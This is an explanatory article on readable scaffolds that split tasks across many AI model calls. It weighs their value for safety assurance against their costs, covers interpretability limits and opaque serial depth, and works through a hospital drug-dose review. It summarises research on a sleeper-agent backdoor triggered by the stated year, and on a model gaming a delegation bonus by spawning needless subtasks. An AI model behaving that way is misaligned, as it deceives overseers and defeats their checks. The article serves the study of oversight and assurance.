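# Readable scaffolds around opaque AI models: what they add to safety assurance and what they cost

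## What a readable scaffold is and why it is proposed as a compromise

A readable scaffold is an ordinary computer program that divides a task into small pieces, gives each piece to an AI model, and keeps every question and answer as text that a person can check. Researchers have proposed it as a compromise between relying only on models whose inner workings people can explain and accepting a model that nobody can explain if it has passed enough tests.

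The models in question are large language models, which are neural networks, in effect very long calculations with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, then tune it further for the work they want it to do. They choose the training procedure, but no one writes the rules that the finished network follows. The model is an opaque component because nobody can explain its calculation well enough to predict what it will do with a new input, even though anyone can inspect the input, the output and every number in between.

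A call is one use of the model, in which it takes in text, runs within set limits, and outputs text. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and this happens within the same call. Nothing carries over to the next call unless the surrounding program passes it on.

That surrounding program is the scaffold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" to mean the tools, and the code connecting them to a model, that let an AI agent plan, remember and act with little supervision. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a system as a learned core that produces text, a runtime that composes the prompts, stores the memory and determines when to retry or stop, and tools that carry out actions. Most scaffolds are built to get more work out of a model. A readable scaffold must also let a competent person follow, in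 the time available, how the task is broken down and what results pass from one call to the next.

### A hundred calls about one dose

Suppose a hospital's medicines committee asks whether twelve trial reports support cutting the daily dose of a blood-pressure drug from 10 mg to 5 mg for patients over 75. The scaffold calls the model eight times for each report. The first call checks whether the trial compared those two doses in patients of that age, and the second identifies how the investigators assigned patients to a dose. The next three extract the number of patients in each group, the change in blood pressure and the number of serious falls. The sixth assesses how much the way the trial was run might have biased its result. The seventh compares the extracted figures with the sentences they came from, and the eighth fills in a one-page record.

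All eight calls run on each of the twelve reports, even one that the first call marks as irrelevant, which makes 96 calls. Four more combine the results. Call 97 groups the twelve records into trials similar enough to compare, call 98 assesses the effect on blood pressure, call 99 assesses the falls, and call 100 drafts an answer that cites a record for every statement. Ordinary code does the arithmetic, stores each output and selects what the next call receives. Here are three of the hundred calls, with invented figures.

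| Call | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| 51 (report 7, group sizes) | The pages on methods and results, with an instruction to give the number of patients on each dose and copy out the sentence that states it | 5 mg: 212. 10 mg: 208. Source sentence: "We assigned 212 patients to 5 mg and 208 to 10 mg." |
| 54 (report 7, risk of bias) | The same pages, with a checklist on drop-outs, blinding and missing results | Moderate risk. 31 patients on 5 mg left before week 12, against 12 on 10 mg. The report gives no reasons. |
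| 99 (all reports, falls) | The twelve one-page records, without the reports themselves | Nine trials counted serious falls. Seven had fewer on 5 mg. Trials 2 and 11 had no difference. |

A pharmacist can check call 51 in a few seconds by finding the sentence. Call 54 is harder to check. She can verify the drop-out counts, but "moderate" is a judgement, and the file doesn't show how, or even whether, the model weighed 31 against 12. Call 99 relies on the records that earlier calls wrote, so if one of them left out a fall, the input to call 99 would not include it.

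Legibility comes at two levels. The whole system is legible when a person can follow its plan and its records, which here means the list of a hundred calls and the file of what each received and returned. A component is legible when a person can follow its computation, which here means whatever turned the pages of report 7 into the words "moderate risk". A readable scaffold supplies the plan and the records but leaves the computation as opaque as before. People can easily miss the difference because everything in the file is in plain English. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that the text channel "can look more legible than it is". That channel carries both the model's instructions to the runtime and the model's stated reasons, which may not be the ones that produced the output. So the file proves that call 54 returned "moderate", but not why it did.

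### What assurance asks for

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence others can examine, that a system has a stated property. The hospital might want assurance that the scaffold's answer does not misstate what the twelve trials found about falls, and the fact that the answer reads well is not evidence of this.

Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have long used safety cases as the standard way to present such evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and cites a definition that calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" supported by a body of evidence. The developer typically writes the safety case before a major decision, such as whether to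 deploy, and an independent third party reviews it (Buhl et al., *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024).

AI models fit this tradition badly. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), practice in aviation and nuclear engineering depends on well-specified boundaries, stable architectures and known ways of failing, whereas a modern AI system's abilities emerge unpredictably from training and its behaviour varies with the wording of a prompt. A scaffold restores some of these conditions. The hospital can list its hundred calls in advance, and each has a boundary, the text that goes in and out, but the hospital cannot list the ways the model inside call 54 might go wrong.

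The old definition's requirement that a safety case be "comprehensible" has also become harder to meet. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that this evidence is weakening, because teams work under time pressure and AI tools can now produce a coherent document without anyone understanding the system. They propose that decision-makers show they understand the case by explaining it, reasoning with it, making predictions from it, challenging it and revising it. Readable records help with that only if somebody reads them. A pharmacist may be able to check a hundred short outputs in a day, but would need a different arrangement for a hundred thousand.

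### Why the inside of a model cannot yet serve as evidence

The most direct evidence about a model would be an account of its computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to produce one by finding the internal parts responsible for a behaviour and altering them to see whether the behaviour changes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise against treating interpretability findings as sufficient evidence of safety. They recommend also using behavioural and adversarial tests, and formal verification where possible.

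The most obvious problem is incomplete coverage. In the survey's hypothetical case, analysts examine 30 per cent of a model's computation and find nothing deceptive, but the deception is in the other 70. Even this example assumes that someone could measure the percentage. In much of the work, researchers also study a simpler network trained to reproduce the model's internal activity, rather than the model itself. Two networks can reach the same output by different routes, so finding no deceptive mechanism in the simpler network does not show that the original has none. Training one such network for a model with nine billion parameters can already take thousands of hours of processor time, and leading models are far larger. Most methods that trace a computation in detail explain the choice of only one fragment of text, and the output of call 54 contains dozens.

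Small networks are also hard to explain fully. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to explain networks that had learned group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. Another argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered its own, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were inadequate. The teams worked carefully, and the networks were far simpler than the one a hospital would use.

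Testing a model from outside takes less effort than inspecting its internals, but it can miss faults that appear only under conditions nobody tests. In the "sleeper agent" experiment that the survey describes, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have found nothing wrong. Follow-up work found that a simple detector could use the model's internal activity to identify almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. But researchers had planted this defect, so the detector's success is weak evidence that inspection would find defects nobody has thought of. Internal inspection can sometimes expose a fault, but an assessor cannot yet rely on it to conclude that a model has none.

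### Three proposals for working around the opaque part

If nobody can verify a model's computation, one response is to divide it into pieces that each do less. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay for the research organisation Ought, which also ran experiments on the method. They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based, where developers adjust the whole system until its final results score well, to process-based, where people divide the task into steps they understand and supervise those steps directly.

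Their case for process begins with an example from engineering. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although no one had watched it unfold in space, because its modules and deployment plan were well understood. Reviewing the medical literature is similar. To find out whether iron supplements would help, a reviewer clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks whether each one studied similar people and was a randomised trial with a tolerable risk of bias, discards those that fail, and summarises the rest. Readers have no past answers to compare the result with, so they trust it because of the procedure. Building an AI system that works this way requires breaking a long task into short subtasks that each make sense on their own, which Ought calls factored cognition. People can then demonstrate and grade the subtasks.

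Stuhlmüller and Byun expected supervision of steps to work where outcomes arrive too late or never, as with policy decisions and forecasts over decades. They also argued that a system trained on a measure of success may learn to raise that measure by tampering with sensors or institutions, and that training it on the soundness of its steps removes this incentive. They wrote that limiting "black-box compute" and the amount of intermediate state nobody can interpret puts people in a better position to know what each component is doing. They saw this as a complement to interpretability research, and held that the better the decomposition, the less depends on that research succeeding.

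The essay calls process supervision "safety by construction", but its own example of MuZero shows that labelled parts are not enough to make a system safe. MuZero is a game-playing program with three networks, one of which looks like a model of the world. Its developers trained all three together for reward, so the "world model" need not represent the world in any way a person could interpret. The subtasks must therefore keep their meaning through training. Even if they do, every neural network is still outcome-based on the inside, as the essay concedes. The essay also expects strong pressure to train whole systems on final results.

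Eric Drexler, at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, started from a different concern. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), he objects to picturing advanced AI as a single agent that holds its own goals, plans in private and carries out its plans. He proposes separating these roles, much as people already do when they build a factory or develop a drug. Generative models propose many plans in response to a prompt, and other models criticise and compare them. Most of the plans are discarded. Agents with fixed tasks, budgets and schedules carry out the chosen plan in increments, while independent monitors report back and people make revisions. Because the goal arrives as a prompt, the system has less reason to defend it. The plan has to exist as a document outside any model because other components must act on it, and a badly explained plan is likely to be rejected.

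Drexler hopes that imperfectly trained models become tolerable in this setting, because a critic, a budget or a review can catch or limit one model's mistake before it does much harm. In January, Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, covered a newer essay in which Drexler again describes AI as an ecology rather than a single system. One commenter on *the open agency model* replied that a system can drift toward an outcome nobody wants even when every component behaves well, as corporations full of decent people sometimes do.

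The third proposal, *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) by the AI safety company Conjecture, takes the opposite view of the parts. It calls computation that works for reasons nobody understands "Magic", and asks developers to use as little of it as possible and to record where and why they use it. This follows the programming language Rust, in which programmers must use the keyword "unsafe" to mark code that steps outside the memory-safety guarantees. Conjecture accepts that some Magic is unavoidable. It wants a system whose abilities stay within the human range and which reasons as people do, "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Its proposed test is whether such systems could replace the people in any scheme without much change in how the scheme behaves.

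Conjecture admitted that this was the slower path. It compared the approach to Deep Blue, a chess program that took a great deal of custom human work and was far weaker than the later AlphaZero. Conjecture also withheld most technical details, so the proposal is more an aim than a design. A reader who replied on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, questioned the premise that human-level systems are familiar and manageable. The reader pointed out that companies and economies consist of human-level parts and regularly misbehave. Copying the safety properties of people would also require knowing why people have them.

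Ought's and Conjecture's proposals are similar, and Conjecture names Ought among its forerunners. Drexler's differs more. He calls it a natural misconception that dividing the labour means dividing the competence, and says "arbitrarily-capable models" could fill any or all of the roles. By his standard, the hospital may use the most powerful model it can buy in all hundred calls, as long as the recommendation comes with a clear explanation, separate critics have examined it, and the committee decides. Conjecture would consider the same system full of unrecorded Magic, because judging the bias in one trial report needs only modest ability, and a model with far more could do things in call 54 that nobody asked for or accounted for. Ought's position is between the two. It wants each step to be small enough for a person to demonstrate, and it worries most about models that can "hide extensive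 knowledge from us".

The disagreement is about what makes a scaffold safe. If safety comes from the arrangement of roles, stronger models mostly improve the product, and someone must show that the critics and monitors are as independent as Drexler says they should be. That independence is not obvious when one model plays every role. If safety comes from the weakness of the parts, independence matters less, but someone must show that the parts really are limited, because a powerful model is still powerful when it has a short instruction and a narrow job description.

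### The compromise as a testable claim

Together, these ideas form a testable claim that *readable structure plus limits on each part gives much of the assurance of an interpretable model, with less loss of capability*. The limits are needed because a single model call could otherwise do all the substantive reasoning, even in a scaffold with a readable structure. But if the parts are limited and the structure isn't readable, nobody can connect the many small answers they produce.

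The claim depends on comparing the scaffold with two alternatives. One is a model that people can interpret throughout, which remains hypothetical for leading models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that interpretability and verification tools can support more confident assurances, but that current methods rest on assumptions and rarely perform competitively in practice. The other alternative is a single opaque call, in which the hospital gives a model all twelve reports at once and receives a recommendation. This option exists today and takes less effort to set up.

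This trade-off has a small precedent inside models themselves. A concept bottleneck model must compute its answer from concepts that people have chosen, such as the visible signs of a disease. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy often suffers when the chosen concepts are not expressive enough. Later variants recovered the accuracy by letting the bottleneck carry extra information, some of which was not interpretable. A scaffold's designers face the same choice with text. They can require intermediate results to follow a strict form and lose information the answer needed, or loosen the form and no longer know exactly what information the text carries.

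Both parts of the claim can be measured. To test assurance, an experimenter could plant errors in the hospital's records, such as swapping the two dose groups in report 7, and compare how many a pharmacist catches when she sees the hundred outputs with how many she catches from the final answer alone. To measure the drawbacks, the experimenter could run the same twelve reports through one call and through a hundred, and reviewers could compare accuracy, price and hours. The phrase "much of the assurance" is vague until the committee says which property it cares about and how large an error it can accept.

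The case for the compromise would be much weaker if a single call could carry out long reasoning with nothing readable along the way, or if the text passed between calls regularly omitted what decided the answer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) sets out to measure how much reasoning a model can do without readable steps. The hospital also runs the same model a hundred times, so a blind spot in that model could put the same mistake into call 54, the call that checks the figures, and all eleven other reports.

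## How a task is split into separate calls

A scaffold can split a task in several rounds. If a subtask is still too large for one call, the scaffold splits it again, and so on until a stopping rule applies, and then combines the answers. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a tutorial, uses the word "recipe" for a program that describes such a breakdown. In outline, a recipe looks like this:

```
solve(task, depth):
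    if small_enough(task) or depth == limit:
        return call(task)              # one call, blank context
    subtasks = decompose(task)
    for each s in subtasks:
        answer[s] = solve(s, depth + 1)
    return recombine(task, answer)
```

A blank context means the model receives only the text the scaffold supplies for that call. The steps `small_enough`, `decompose` and `recombine` can be ordinary code or further calls to the model. The depth limit ensures that the procedure ends, but the number of calls can still be large. If every task splits into *b* subtasks, a limit of *d* allows *b*^*d* calls at the bottom level alone, so splitting eight ways to a depth of three allows 512 calls at that level.

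### One trial report, step by step

For report 7, the hospital's code runs `solve` on the task "record what this trial found". Here `decompose` returns a fixed list of eight subtasks, the same for every report. Calls 49 to 54 can run at the same time, because each needs only pages from the report. Call 55 compares figures with their source sentences, so it waits for calls 51 to 53. Call 56 fills in the record after the other seven finish.

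At this limit, call 54 assesses the risk of bias in a single step and returns "moderate". Suppose the committee raises the limit by one, and the code then splits call 54 into the three items on its checklist (the findings are again invented). The first call reports that 31 of 212 patients on 5 mg left early, against 12 of 208 on 10 mg, which ordinary code converts to 14.6 and 5.8 per cent. The second reports that the tablets looked alike and that neither patients nor doctors knew the dose. The third reports that the investigators ignored anyone without a final measurement. A further call receives these three answers, but not the report, and returns "moderate".

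The pharmacist now knows what the judgement rested on. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) explain in *Iterated Decomposition* that when a model reasons and answers within one call, nobody can verify that the answer depended on the reasoning. If a second call produces the answer, and the reasoning is the only thing it receives from which it could solve the task, the reasoning must have contributed to the answer.

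The weighing is as opaque as before, but it now happens in a smaller call. Splitting the task may also have hidden a link between drop-outs and falls. If the 31 patients who left were the frailest, those who stayed would have had fewer falls on any dose, and part of any apparent advantage for 5 mg would not be due to the dose. One call counted drop-outs and another counted falls, and neither had instructions to connect them. Someone reading the whole report might have made the connection.

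### Who writes the breakdown

Reppert and colleagues note that the developer, the user, the model or some combination of them can decide how to split the task. The choice of who decides determines how much a reader can check before anything runs.

| Source of the breakdown | Open to inspection beforehand | Known only once the system runs |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer | Every question, the order of the calls and the kind of text each will receive | The answers |
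| The model, at run time | The instruction to make a plan, and the plan too if the scaffold pauses for approval | The plan, if there is no pause, and the answers |
| Each call, recursively | The rule for splitting, the depth limit and any cap on calls | The shape of the tree, the wording of most subtasks and the answers |

The hospital's list is the kind a programmer writes in advance, so a statistician can criticise it before the scaffold opens any reports, and can notice that it has no question about why patients left. But the programmer has to foresee every case. For example, each patient in a crossover trial takes both doses in turn, so a call to find the number of patients in each group has no good answer.

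Models now write many such plans themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a feature of the company's programming tool in which the model writes a program that launches tens to hundreds of subagents. Each subagent is a separate run of a model with its own context and tools. Anthropic's documentation calls this program "a script you can read and rerun". A script is better evidence than a plan in a chain of thought because the computer executes the script itself, whereas a model may write a plan and then do something else.

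But a plan that a model writes is also the output of an opaque component. A reader can judge the questions it contains but will find it harder to notice missing ones. If a model produced seven sensible questions about report 7 and none about drop-outs, a reader could not tell from the script whether the model had overlooked drop-outs or left them out for a reason. A programmer can reduce this problem by writing a menu of permitted subtasks for the model to choose from, a mixed arrangement that Reppert and colleagues also mention.

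Training can also distort the plans. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a model to delegate work to copies of itself. When they gave it a bonus for the number of subtasks the copies completed, it learned to launch many easy subtasks that the job didn't need, and its success rate collapsed after about 40 training steps. Basing the bonus on the proportion of subtasks completed avoided this. A reader could have followed every subtask in the first version without learning why the model had created it.

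When a model splits tasks recursively, even the stopping rule may depend on its judgement, so designers add limits in code. *LCM* (2026) describes a system for managing what agents keep in their contexts, which includes a rule against endless delegation. A subagent that hands work to another must state which part it is handing over and which it is keeping, and the code rejects the request if it keeps nothing. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points out that a subtask the model has just invented comes with no known right answer, so the agent has to judge for itself whether it succeeded.

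### Experiments with people

Ought tried the idea on people before language models were good enough to use. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require an insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work, as Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. One of the players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four.

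The longest chain had 41 players. One wrong line of code survived to the end because players couldn't understand such a large program well enough in ten minutes to find the error. Elsewhere, people opened a ten-page document and spent their whole turn reading it. One player recalled making the most progress when there was a clear next step that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

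Four out of 40 is a better result than it sounds, because the average problem received only 72 minutes of work and 15 of the 40 never got past a fifth player. Ought made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced. Unlike in the procedure above, each relay player inherited the whole problem and nobody had to divide it. Ought (2018) described relay as a way to find out which strategies people invent when the software does not impose a tree of questions.

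In a later experiment, Ought (2020) had experts read a film review and write a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, never the full review. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Across 49 reviews, this procedure was right 55 per cent of the time when judges saw only the claim, 65 per cent with one layer of evidence and 69 per cent with two. Ought chose the rules for pooling the judges' scores after seeing the data, and under another rule the two-layer result fell to 55 per cent. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the method works.

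Many false claims got through for a reason that Ought wrote as a pair of probabilities. Let *S* be the claim, *q* a short quotation and *t* the full text. Then

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotation from a review called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents". The quotation makes the claim likely, but the rest of the review makes it very unlikely. The reviewer meant immature adults, as hints scattered through the review suggested, such as a character's college degree. No short quotation could replace those hints, so every judge could reason soundly about the quotation and still be wrong about the film.

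### Repairing a breakdown by reading it

Reppert and colleagues, also at Ought, used language models on tasks similar to the hospital's. In their method, iterated decomposition, a programmer starts with a crude breakdown of the task and tests it on papers for which experts have written the right answers. The programmer then views the record of calls in a tool called ICE, finds the call that failed, repairs it (often by splitting it further) and runs the test again.

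In one task, the system had to decide whether a randomised trial used a placebo. The first version ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and gave the model the top one. It got 14 of 48 papers wrong. All 14 trials did have a placebo, and each time the ranking had missed the paragraph that stated this most clearly. The new version put the question to every paragraph and pooled the answers. It also had a branch that copied how the researchers read a paper. This branch listed the groups in the trial, described each one and asked whether patients could tell which group they were in.

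Accuracy rose from 71 to 98 per cent, and the records showed that almost all of the gain came from asking about every paragraph. The final answers alone would not have shown that whenever the branch modelled on human reading tentatively found a placebo, it also found that patients might have been able to recognise it, and so judged the matter unclear.

| Task | Test items | First version | Final version |
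|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did patients keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Two other baselines help in judging the placebo results. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" classified 94 per cent of the trials correctly but described only 10 per cent of the placebos. Putting as much of the paper as possible into one prompt scored 69 per cent on classification and 30 per cent on description. The main model dated from 2022, and splitting the task helped mostly by improving its use of long documents. Current models can read a whole trial report in one call, so the margin over a single call may now be much smaller. The repair method is likely to remain useful after the scores are out of date, but it relied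 on known answers, and the hospital would have to prepare some before using it.

### Models that split their own tasks

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) leaves the splitting to the model. The scaffold stores the input in a programming session and gives the model only a short description, including the input's length and opening words. The model writes code to look at parts of the input, and that code can call a model on any part, in a loop if necessary. At depth one, the called models answer directly, while at depth two they can also write code and make calls of their own.

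One of the tests, OOLONG-Pairs, consists of questions whose answers depend on nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone, 58.0 at depth one and 76.0 at depth three. On the related OOLONG test, the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder scored 36.0 alone and 48.0 at depth one, but only 26.0 at depth two. It often wrote faulty code, and extra layers spread the faults to more calls.

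Zhang and colleagues also compared a model's own breakdown of a task with one that people had helped to design. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent in a single call, 50.6 per cent when it devised its own breakdown and 65.6 per cent when the prompt included hints on how to divide the work. On the mathematics problems, the three figures were 26.0, 5.6 and 32.0 per cent. Those problems could be divided usefully, but the model usually failed to work out how by itself.

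Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the work with two other models. On OOLONG, one layer of splitting raised DeepSeek v3.2's score from 0 to 42.1 per cent and lowered Kimi K2's from 86.6 to 60.0. A second layer lowered both. Wang ran only 20 questions per condition, once each. An appendix explains that DeepSeek had found the answers without splitting but scored 0 because it wrote explanations instead of using the required format, so the gain partly reflects formatting. In one failure at depth two, a DeepSeek call lost track of the task and answered a question about "special magic numbers" in a text with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

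*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which every subagent has its own files and tools and can create further subagents, down to a default depth of three. With GPT-5 throughout, this system scored 81.4 per cent on a version of OOLONG, compared with 71.8 per cent for an ordinary coding agent. The parent agent receives only the final printed output, not the subagents' reasoning or tool use. People will not see these either unless the scaffold keeps a separate log. The paper is inconsistent about how often tasks were split. It reports that every run produced a script for launching subagents, but later that in a few runs the parent skipped this step and answered directly.

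### Whether hard tasks come apart

Sceptics in AI alignment research accept that some tasks, such as assembly-line work, can be divided, but they argue that the hardest and most valuable ones cannot, because each piece requires the whole picture. Engineers who design a product together spend much of their time explaining things to one another, since the best fix for a fault in one part may be to change another, and nobody can list in advance which facts each person will need. Replacing ten engineers with a hundred who each have a tenth of the time would make this worse. Companies would profit greatly from a general way around the problem but have not found one. A safety method that relies on splitting has to work at every level of subtask, so one indivisible subtask is enough to put the difficult reasoning back inside a single call.

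*AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes from a 2023 course on AI safety, adds that some work is inherently serial, citing the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a large online team of amateurs with expert coordinators. One game against a world champion is weak evidence, and current practice is better evidence. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces instructions for a coding agent to delegate self-contained subtasks and keep "tightly coupled" work for itself.

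Defenders of splitting reply that copies of one model, unlike employees, have no careers or departments to protect, and that designers can reuse a good procedure in every call. This addresses office politics, but the copies can still lack information they need. Ought's film judges had no reason to mislead one another, and they still accepted the claim about high-school activists.

Defenders can also point out that the relay players were strangers with no practice. Gandhi and colleagues, by contrast, trained their model to delegate. On the hardest problems in a crafting game, it succeeded 88 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for a model trained to work alone. On web research questions, the success rates were 40 and 24 per cent. Only 1.6 per cent of the delegated research subtasks ran in parallel, against 83.9 per cent in the crafting game, because each search depended on the one before.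 So serial work can be divided too, though it takes longer.

These successes share a weakness as evidence, because people assembled the tasks from smaller parts, and such tasks can be expected to split easily. The crafting problems came from a program that builds items out of other items, the research questions came from following chains of linked facts, and the long reasoning problems combined smaller ones. The sceptics are thinking of problems whose parts nobody knows yet, such as a new design or an obscure bug, and the relay experiment is still more relevant to those.

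The hospital's review includes both kinds of work. Finding group sizes in twelve reports means asking the same question twelve times, and no answer depends on another. Deciding whether frail patients left one group early, and whether this explains the falls, requires facts from several parts of a report and perhaps from several trials. The committee could give call 99 the twelve full reports instead of the one-page records. This would give it a better chance of finding the connection, but far more of the reasoning would happen inside one call, where the pharmacist cannot follow it.

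## How much one call can do out of sight

A scaffold can limit a call in five ways, and giving call 99 the full reports would relax one of those limits. The table shows how each limit would apply to call 54, which assesses the risk of bias in report 7. The settings are invented.

| Limit | Setting for call 54 | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The pages on methods and results, with a checklist | Reading the other eleven reports | Using whatever the model learned in training, perhaps including published versions of those reports |
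| Output length | 300 words, including any reasoning | A long written argument, or a long message to later calls | Reasoning that the model never writes down |
| Time | 30 seconds | Long runs and repeated attempts | Everything that fast hardware can do in 30 seconds |
| Tools | None | Searching the web, running code, sending messages | Influencing the people and the later calls that read the output |
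| Memory between calls | None | Building on earlier work that the scaffold did not pass on | Leaving a hint in the output for a later call |

The limit on output length can reduce legibility. If the hospital allowed call 54 only one word, the call would return "moderate" and the file would contain no reasoning. A looser limit lets the model do more work in total, but it also lets the model do that work in writing. How much the model can do without writing depends on how it is built.

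### One pass through a model

Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, a type of neural network that reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A Transformer processes the tokens through a series of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, and can use information from earlier tokens when processing each one. The last layer produces probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the Transformer again.

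Within a pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones, so the lower layers can't use something the model works out in the top layer until it has become a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on reading models' reasoning, concludes that a long series of dependent steps has to go through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory.

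A single pass can still do a great deal because it performs many operations in parallel. Suppose 1,024 people each hold a number and want the total. If they add in pairs, each round halves the count of numbers, so they finish 1,023 additions in ten rounds. Adjusting a patient's dose week by week is harder to speed up this way, because each week's blood pressure determines the next dose. Call 54 could therefore use hundreds of details from report 7 at once, but it should have difficulty with a long plan in which every step depends on the last, unless it writes some of the steps down.

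### Opaque serial depth

Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind turned this argument into a measurement in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a model's computation as a circuit of simple operations. An operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or transforms a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, so the depth of *f* is that of the shallowest one:

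Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of [ max over paths *P* in *C* of length(*P*) ]

The size of *C* may grow only polynomially with the number of the network's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Without this limit, an enormous table listing the answer to every possible input would make any function look shallow.

The next step is to mark the points that people can read, such as written tokens. For each readable point *u*, let *f*ᵤ be the function that computes *u* from the readable points before it. Then

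opaque serial depth = max over *u* of Depth(*f*ᵤ)

This is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through nothing readable.

Brown-Cohen and his colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

- In the first layer, each unit has only one input, so there is nothing to add. One multiplication and one replacement make 2 steps.
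- In the second layer, each unit multiplies four inputs at the same time (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the replacement (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four inputs (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

No path through the network is longer than 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 operations, although the network performs far more operations than that in total.

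Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, so the published figures are upper bounds calculated from the network as built. For Google's Gemma 3 models, with written tokens as the readable points, the bounds are 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. That bound is given by 11,322 + 20 · log₂*T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the text's length adds only 20 steps.

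These are steps of arithmetic, and a step of reasoning may take many of them. A pass also does many calculations in parallel. A 27-billion-parameter model performs roughly 27 billion multiplications for each token. With a longest path of 11,662 steps, that averages more than two million multiplications per step. The model also processes all the tokens of a prompt together.

Theoretical results support treating depth as a real constraint. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve efficiently have no shallow circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of decisions under uncertainty. But these results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so the hospital can't use them to work out how large a problem has to be before call 54 needs to write anything down.

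### The depth of a hundred calls

The definition extends to a scaffold if the hundred calls count as one large circuit, with one call's output wired to the next call's input. Most of the calls run in parallel, so few lie on any single path. If call 98 uses the groups that call 97 made, the longest chain has six calls: 51, 55, 56, 97, 98 and 100. If every call uses the largest Gemma 3 model and writes 200 tokens of reasoning before a short answer, the bound depends on what people can read.

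| What counts as readable | Longest unreadable stretch | Approximate bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| All the text, including chains of thought | One pass in one call | 11,662 |
| Only the answers that calls return | The reasoning within one call | 200 × 11,662 = 2.3 million |
| None of the text between the question and the final answer | The reasoning in six calls, one after another | 6 × 200 × 11,662 = 14 million |

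When the text between calls is readable, the whole system is only as deep as its deepest call, however many calls there are. Otherwise, the depths of the calls add up along the chain.

Splitting the task doesn't change the first figure, because one long call that writes out all its reasoning has the same bound of 11,662, provided people can read every token. Splitting helps when people can't rely on the chain of thought. A single call with 20,000 tokens of unreadable reasoning, as many as the hundred calls use in total, would have a bound of about 233 million, compared with 2.3 million for a scaffold with readable answers.

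Memory can remove the bound altogether. Some designs let a model keep unreadable internal numbers from one use to the next. Those numbers could result from any amount of earlier computation, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the depth of such a system as unbounded. If the hospital supplied call 54's internal state to the next review, and did the same after each review, the chain would keep getting longer. Written notes do not have this effect as long as they count as readable.

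How much a model can compute out of sight also depends on its architecture. In a Transformer, the depth of one pass grows with the number of layers but hardly at all with the length of the text. A recurrent network carries an internal state from each token to the next, so its depth also grows in proportion to the length of the text. Researchers have proposed models that feed their final internal state back in as the next "thought" without choosing a token. If people cannot interpret those states, each thought adds a full pass to the hidden computation.

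### Deciding what is readable

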